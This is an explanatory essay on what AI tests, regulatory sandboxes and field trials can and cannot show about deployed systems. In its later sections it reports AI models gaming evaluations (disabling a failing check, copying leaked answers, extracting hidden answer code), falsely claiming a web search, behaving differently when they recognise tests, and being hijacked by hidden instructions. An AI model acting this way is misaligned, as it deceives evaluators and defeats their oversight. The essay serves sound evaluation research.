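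The sandbox began in April 2025. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, described the support for the 12 selected systems as high-level training and advice. The main product was a set of 16 guides, which AESIA published in December 2025. The OECD lists two introductory guides, technical guides on particular requirements, and a manual of checklists that firms can use to assess themselves. Participants, national authorities and expert advisers contributed to the guides.

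The guides aren't binding. *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, presents them as a practical reference until the technical standards under the Act are ready. That makes them valuable to a small firm writing its first risk assessment. But they came out seven months before the Omnibus amended the Act, so a firm should check that the advice still matches the law.

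Buyers learn much less from the guides, which explain how to comply, partly through hypothetical examples. A hospital or a benefits office can't learn from them how well the 12 real systems worked.

### More money after entering a sandbox

The best numbers on any sandbox come from finance. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) studied the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox. They found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The firms were also more likely to survive and patented more.

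Young firms often raise more money as they grow, so comparing each firm only with its own past would exaggerate the sandbox's effect. Because firms entered at different times, the researchers could compare those that had entered with similar firms that had not. In an invented example, a firm raises £1 million in the year before it enters and £1.3 million in the year after, while similar firms that haven't entered go from £1 million to £1.13 million. The researchers would attribute only the difference between £1.3 million and £1.13 million, about 15%, to the sandbox.

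The regulator picks the firms, and if it is good at spotting promising companies, some of them would have attracted investors anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones reduces this problem, because both groups passed the same selection, but doesn't fully remove it. An earlier version of the study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, reports similar results from a comparison with firms that didn't enter and from one based on the timing of entry.

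The paper suggests that investors learn more about a firm from its admission to the sandbox, and that the firm then faces lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty. Both explanations are plausible without the product being any safer. Investors make money when a firm grows and don't usually lose any when a customer takes out an unsuitable loan. A firm with a harmful product could also raise more money once its legal position was clearer. To learn about safety, researchers would have to compare customers' losses and complaints at firms inside and outside the sandbox.

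### What the designs leave out

Unlike the financial study, the AI trials don't show what would have happened without the sandbox. They are also very small, and Utah's has only one company. The MHRA accepted about one applicant in seven in its second phase and chose them partly to cover different regulatory problems. All the firms volunteered, and a developer that expects an embarrassing result has little reason to apply. An error rate from such a group is a poor guide to the products a hospital will find on the market.

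Close supervision causes a different problem, because it prevents a trial from measuring how many people the AI would hurt without it. The Airlock kept AI output away from patients' care, and Utah had a clinician approve every renewal. These were the right safeguards for the patients.

Some trials did have good comparisons. The SmartGuideline trial compared the product with a baseline model, and the TORTUS trial compared the product with its safeguards on and off. These comparisons show whether a feature of the product works, but not whether patients do better with the product than without it. That depends on how often people make the same mistakes, and clinicians who advised the Airlock admitted they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription.

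A regulator could fairly reply that the aim was to find out where the rules fail, not to measure harm. For that purpose, seven varied products are more useful than 700 similar ones, and one clear failure can be enough. The work on Nu, a health coach app for people on a weight loss programme, showed the MHRA that a disclaimer won't settle whether a product is a medical device. Workshop participants gave weight to disclaimers and careful wording when they discussed the app's purpose in the abstract. When they saw concrete versions, they judged it mainly by what it did, and several harmless features together began to look like a medical device.

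This reply works for the Airlock and Spain, as long as nobody cites participation as proof that a product is safe, but it doesn't work for Utah. The state's Department of Commerce describes its task as evaluating "whether a company can use AI safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief" and calls each agreement a "controlled test". But the results so far compare the AI's recommendations with the reviewing doctors' opinions, without comparing its patients to similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

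### A trial built to measure safety

Utah could get that comparison without refusing anybody. It could randomly choose half of the people who sign up to use the AI now, and have the other half renew through their usual clinic for six months before starting. The financial study also staggered entry, but here the order would be random, so neither the company nor the state could put the easy patients first.

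The state would have to decide beforehand what counts as harm. Dangerous renewals can harm patients, but so can going without diabetes tablets or antidepressants because the AI wrongly held up a request. The AI didn't recommend renewal in 28% of cases. Doctors with no tie to Doctronic should judge the decisions from full medical records, without knowing whether the AI or a clinician made them.

It would also need many more patients. If serious problems follow 1% of ordinary renewals, the trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the AI doubles this rate to 2%. The first two phases together cover 1,250 patients, on the per-patient reading, and have no comparison group. If serious problems follow only one in 1,000 ordinary renewals, detecting a doubling would take about 23,500 patients in each group.

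Made-up patients are a better way to start testing for dangers that rare. Testers could submit several hundred invented requests, include in some of them a hazardous combination of drugs or a symptom that should stop the renewal, and count how many of these the system misses. Nobody would be at risk, and the state could repeat the test after every update. The test would cover only the dangers that the testers had thought of, so the state would still have to follow real patients.

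The follow-up should last longer than the prescription. A wrong dose may cause harm within days, but someone whose blood pressure rises unnoticed might not reach a hospital for years. A 12-month trial is too short to capture that, so researchers could instead count how many patients in each group missed a blood test or check-up that their medicine requires.

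## What a passed test shows about a system in use

Even if Utah's trial had no serious errors in its first 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be more than 1%. A regulator or buyer who relies on a passed test is drawing a conclusion about thousands or millions of untested cases, and that conclusion can be wrong even when the testers made no mistakes.

### How much a clean run proves

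Let p be the share of cases in which a system fails. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If a system passes all n test cases and n is more than about 30, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the failure rate were higher than that bound, the system would have had less than a one in 20 chance of passing them all.

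| Clean cases | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in a million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but that many clean tests can't show it. For the benefits office, which sends 50,000 letters a month, 250 perfect test letters are compatible with about 600 seriously wrong ones every month. Ruling out very rare failures takes an impractical number of tests. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), ruling out a rate above one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs.

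Testers need fewer cases if they know where failures can occur. Suppose ordinary software guarantees the correct appeal deadline in every letter except the 2% that go to claimants with two open claims. The office then needs only 600 error-free letters of that kind, instead of 30,000 of every kind, to lower the bound on wrong deadlines across all letters to 1 in 10,000.

A benchmark of ordinary size can give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security vendor's lab, works this out for tests of harmful answers. If a tester starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%, then after 520 prompts with no harmful answers the odds favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours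 the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1.

A clean run is also weaker evidence if it was the tenth attempt. Suppose the letter-writing tool makes a serious error in 1% of letters, and the vendor responds to every failed test with a fix that doesn't work. Each new run of 250 letters has about an 8% chance of coming out clean by luck, so after ten runs the vendor will probably have a clean one. The office should ask how many runs came before it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the related problem of testers stopping when the results look good. Its method gives a running upper limit on the chance of meeting a failure nobody has seen yet, and the limit holds whenever the testers stop.

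All these calculations assume that the cases are independent and that they resemble real ones. OpenAI tested the second assumption on its own products in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of predicting how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. One used difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed. The other used an ordinary sample of past conversations, with the users' identities removed, and had the new model write the next reply. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance, while the ordinary conversations did so 92% of the time.

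Even the better method badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted fewer than two cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was about 35. They attributed most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real one. When they averaged over all categories, the method was also no more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. These are a company's results on its own data, but they are not favorable to it.

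The bound also fails if somebody is searching for failures. Suppose a filter lets a harmful request through for one phrasing in 10,000. An ordinary user would almost never notice. An attacker using a program to try 1,000 phrasings a day will probably find one that works within a couple of weeks, and anybody who reads about it online can then get through every time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict how failures will grow as more people use a model, based on how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour. This can warn developers of failures too rare to appear in their test. But it works best when future queries resemble past ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to try something new.

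### A good score on the wrong quality

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Suppose the benefits office scores clarity with a formula that rewards short words and short sentences. A letter that reads "Your money stops on 3 May. You can appeal." would score very well, although it doesn't tell the claimant how to appeal or by when. Testing 30,000 such letters would give the office a very precise average score, but that score still wouldn't show whether the letters were clear to claimants.

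Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for this problem in 445 benchmarks for language models. They narrowed down more than 46,000 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 and had 29 experts examine those that remained. Of these papers, 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested, as is common for qualities like "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

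The choice of tasks was often weak too. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% took at least some items from data that was easy to get. To show how such data can mislead, Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles awkward ones. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty when they compared models.

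The reviewers made many judgement calls, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, but the gaps are too large for disagreements over coding to explain. The review covers academic benchmarks rather than tests that governments built for their own use, though government testers borrow many academic benchmarks.

One way to check a benchmark is to compare its ranking of models with the rankings from other tests. Two tests of clarity should give roughly the same order, and a test of clarity shouldn't give the same order as a test of arithmetic. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks, which psychologists call convergent and discriminant validity, to 56 AI benchmarks. The benefits office could give 50 people a letter each and ask what they would do next, which would be simpler and better for its purpose.

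### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A model passes a test for a dangerous ability by scoring low, but a low score shows only that the testers, with their prompts, tools and budget, didn't bring the ability out. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for hacking, treats any such result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone with better software, more computing power or a better idea may get more out of it.

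The budget alone can make a large difference. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK institute (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits ten to a thousand times the usual ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, they raised the limit from a typical 64,000 tokens per attempt to 5 million. The models could also summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space, and submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially on hacking, mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line work, but much less on some other benchmarks.

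Newer models usually scored higher at these large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A laboratory that keeps the same budget every year could therefore underestimate each generation by more than the last. But an unchanged test is also the easiest way for a government body to compare models over time.

In half of the main experiment, the model could submit up to 999 answers, and the software gave it feedback on whether each was right. The scores from that half are a better guide to misuse than to everyday usefulness, because a hacker learns at once whether an attack worked.

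Low scores can also come from refusals and faulty tools. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes both problems in a review of 6,390 agent transcripts.

Testers can't prove that an ability is absent, but they can make its absence more plausible by reporting scores at several token budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. If a model solves 4% of hacking tasks with a million tokens, 4% with 10 million and 5% with 100 million, a larger budget probably won't help an attacker much. If it solves 4%, 11% and 23% at those budgets, the testers haven't found its limit, and a report that gave only the 4% would be misleading. Even flat scores apply only to the methods the testers tried.

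### From good answers to real effects

A model can also do well on a test and still make little difference to what people achieve. The best evidence comes from biology, where models score well on knowledge tests and governments worry that they could help a novice make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment Scale AI said it wanted after DualChem, with harmless tasks in a real laboratory.

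Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals, equipment and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no instructions.

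Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This shows no sign of a benefit, but there were too few successes to rule one out. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

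Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. More people in the AI group reached almost every intermediate step of the procedures. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

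Records of participants' questions show where the novices failed to get what the models knew. They could easily get step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But the cloning task required specific DNA sequences and chemicals, and the models often gave wrong ones, which the novices struggled to get corrected. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because handling a pipette is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

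The trial is good evidence that a high benchmark score can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner. It is much weaker evidence about the danger today, because the models date from mid-2025, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and somebody with bad intentions could take longer than eight weeks. A state programme with trained biologists would also be very different from the beginners in the trial. A government therefore shouldn't treat the 5.2% as showing that the models it tests now are safe.

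### When a model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from the UK institute, asked 12 models to judge which records of conversations and coding work came from tests. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

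The figures depend on which records are judged. All the judges found records written by one Claude model the most like real use, so they were partly reacting to its style. Williams and colleagues got a more extreme result with OpenAI's own data. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the tests in every category and mistook only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py" made many of the tests recognizable.

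Their material included tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Apollo Research and OpenAI had introduced these tests in September 2025. Across groups of tests of this kind and others that tempted the model to cheat, the share of runs in which it wrote that it was probably being tested ranged from 1% to 27%. In real conversations, it wrote this about once in 5,500.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. It might behave better because somebody is watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. As an extreme example, suppose a model is harmless whenever it recognises a test and gives a harmful answer 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of test cases, a run of 250 has about an 88% chance of producing no harmful answers. From that result, the formula would put the model's failure rate below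 1.2%, but the rate in real use would be close to 5%.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they detect a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than one percentage point between how they responded to requests when they thought they were being observed and when they didn't. In another study it cites, models behaved much the same whether or not their output stated that they were in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also treats detecting a test and changing behaviour as separate questions. However, Li and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to test awareness.

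So far, most models probably don't behave very differently in tests, but some do, and testers can't identify them just by asking. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model that never mentions the test may still have noticed it. It is more practical to make tests harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. An outside tester would need the developer's data to do this equally well, which gives government bodies another reason to negotiate for it.

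### When a model cheats

Cheating usually raises a score. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, defines it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. An agent may find the answer somewhere it shouldn't look, or pass the automatic marking without doing the task.

CAISI searched its own old test records with an AI tool and had people confirm the successful cases. The following examples come from CAISI:

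- GPT-5 searched the internet for other people's solutions to hacking puzzles and submitted a secret string it found there.
- o4-mini had to fix a fault that set off a check in a program, and disabled the check.
- GPT-4o had to crash a server by exploiting a particular security flaw, and flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding.

On two public benchmarks, each cheating method CAISI identified succeeded in at most 0.3% of records. On CAISI's internal set of real security flaws, cheating succeeded in 4.8% of records. The true rates may be higher because the tool may have missed some cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

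Manual review can easily miss something that occurs in only 0.3% of records. Testers who read 100 records at random have only about a one in four chance of seeing a single case. NIST therefore advises evaluators not to rely on spot checks.

AISI, the UK institute, looked for attempts to cheat as well as successes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for this tried to cheat in at least some hacking tests, and that more capable models didn't consistently try more or less often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often hadn't mentioned the cheating. The institute checks its published results by hand and believes no undetected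 cheating has inflated them, but it expects such checks to get harder.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating made the measurement unreliable, because METR got three very different results depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

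| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR instead relied on other scores from OpenAI and on the general trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

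How to score cheating depends partly on what the reader wants to know. An office that wants software written as instructed should count it as failure, because a program that only looks finished is no use to the office. A security agency may want to count some cheating as evidence of ability, because a model that breaks into the marking system has shown some hacking skill even though it hasn't solved the task.

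METR found the crude cheating reassuring in one respect, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model cheats less, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned to hide what it does. METR said that a traditional test before release can't settle which, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. (OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, mainly to protect confidential material, according to METR.)

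### What changes after the test

A test result applies to one version of a system, with particular tools and users, and all three can change within weeks. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and its successor. Changes to OpenAI's instructions and other adjustments may explain part of this variation, which makes it hard to attribute to the model alone. But that possibility also supports the broader point that the system people use may differ from the one tested two months earlier.

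Giving a model new tools can make new failures possible. GPT-5.4 could pass off a calculation as a web search only because it had a browser. If the benefits office lets claimants email documents to its letter-writing tool, an attacker can hide instructions in an attachment, and earlier tests of the tool won't have covered that. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their predictions after a large change in what a model can do or use.

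Changes among users are more gradual and easier to overlook. When the researchers based their predictions on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The people in the two sets also differed, so the age of the conversations isn't the only explanation. A benefits office could see a similar shift if a factory closed and thousands of people applied for the first time in the same month.

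Repeating the whole test after every update would be expensive, but the office could avoid much of the work by running the old and new versions on the same 30,000 case files and having software compare the amounts, dates and decisions in the letters. If these differ in 4% of letters, caseworkers need to read only 1,200. This finds errors that the update introduced, provided they change an amount, date or decision. It won't find errors that both versions make, so the office still needs its regular audit of real letters.

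### Proving danger and combining weak tests

Defenders of testing can reply that a test that can't prove safety is still useful because it can prove danger. One successful break-in shows that a break-in is possible, however many earlier attempts failed. When CAISI's team hijacked ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI didn't need to know how often this would happen before fixing the flaws. Kaur similarly argues that a reproducible harmful result is strong evidence that a model can produce it, while a clean run barely counts against that capability if the behaviour is rare.

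This is the best argument for government testing of frontier models, and it is sound, but it doesn't extend to the public version of a model. UK AISI ran one of its hacking tests with the filters off and internet access on, and says these conditions don't reflect how developers release the models. Cheating can also produce false alarms, for instance when a model seems to exploit a difficult flaw but has only overloaded the server.

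The failure of a skilled attack can also be good evidence of safety. Kaur gives the example of an attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. Clean answers to about 4,400 routine prompts would shift the odds by the same amount if the question were whether a model fails 0.05% or 0.1% of the time. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no such evidence, however often it succeeds. Testers should therefore try their attacks on models they already know to be safe or unsafe, which is hard because there are few models they can be sure about.

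Passing several weak tests can also give stronger evidence of safety than passing one. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model would pass any one test 50% of the time, and a safe model 90% of the time. After the model passes one test, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 12%. After it passes three tests with unrelated flaws, the chance falls to about 4%.

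This result depends on the tests being unrelated. If instead 40% of dangerous models can recognise all three tests and behave well in each, the pass rate on any single test is still 50%, but the chance of danger after three passes is about 12%, practically the same as after one. Kaur makes the more general point that adding tests can reveal only a limited amount if a model notices that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for all of them.

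A government that wants more certainty should therefore look for tests with different weaknesses rather than add a third benchmark. A test built from past conversations is hard for a model to recognise as a test, but it is unlikely to contain rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Skilled attackers can find some of these rare failures, although the model may detect that they are testing it. A trial with people can show effects that the other two methods cannot, but it is slow and small. The table shows what each kind of test can add.

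| Instrument | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | How models compare on a fixed kind of task, within a margin of error | How often a system will fail with real users, or against an attacker who adapts |
| Unsafeguarded test | That a model can do something dangerous | That it lacks an ability the testers didn't bring out, or that the public version is equally dangerous |
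| Testbed | Which change to a system or its setting made the difference, because testers can repeat the conditions | How the system copes with problems the designers left out |
| Field test | What people do with the output and, with a comparison group, whether it helps them | Rare harms, slow effects, or effects on people unlike the participants |
| Sandbox | Where the rules are unclear, and what a firm must change to comply | How often products of that kind cause harm without close supervision |
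| Monitoring | How often the current version fails in real use, if somebody can check the outputs | That the next version will be safe, or that no harm went unrecorded |
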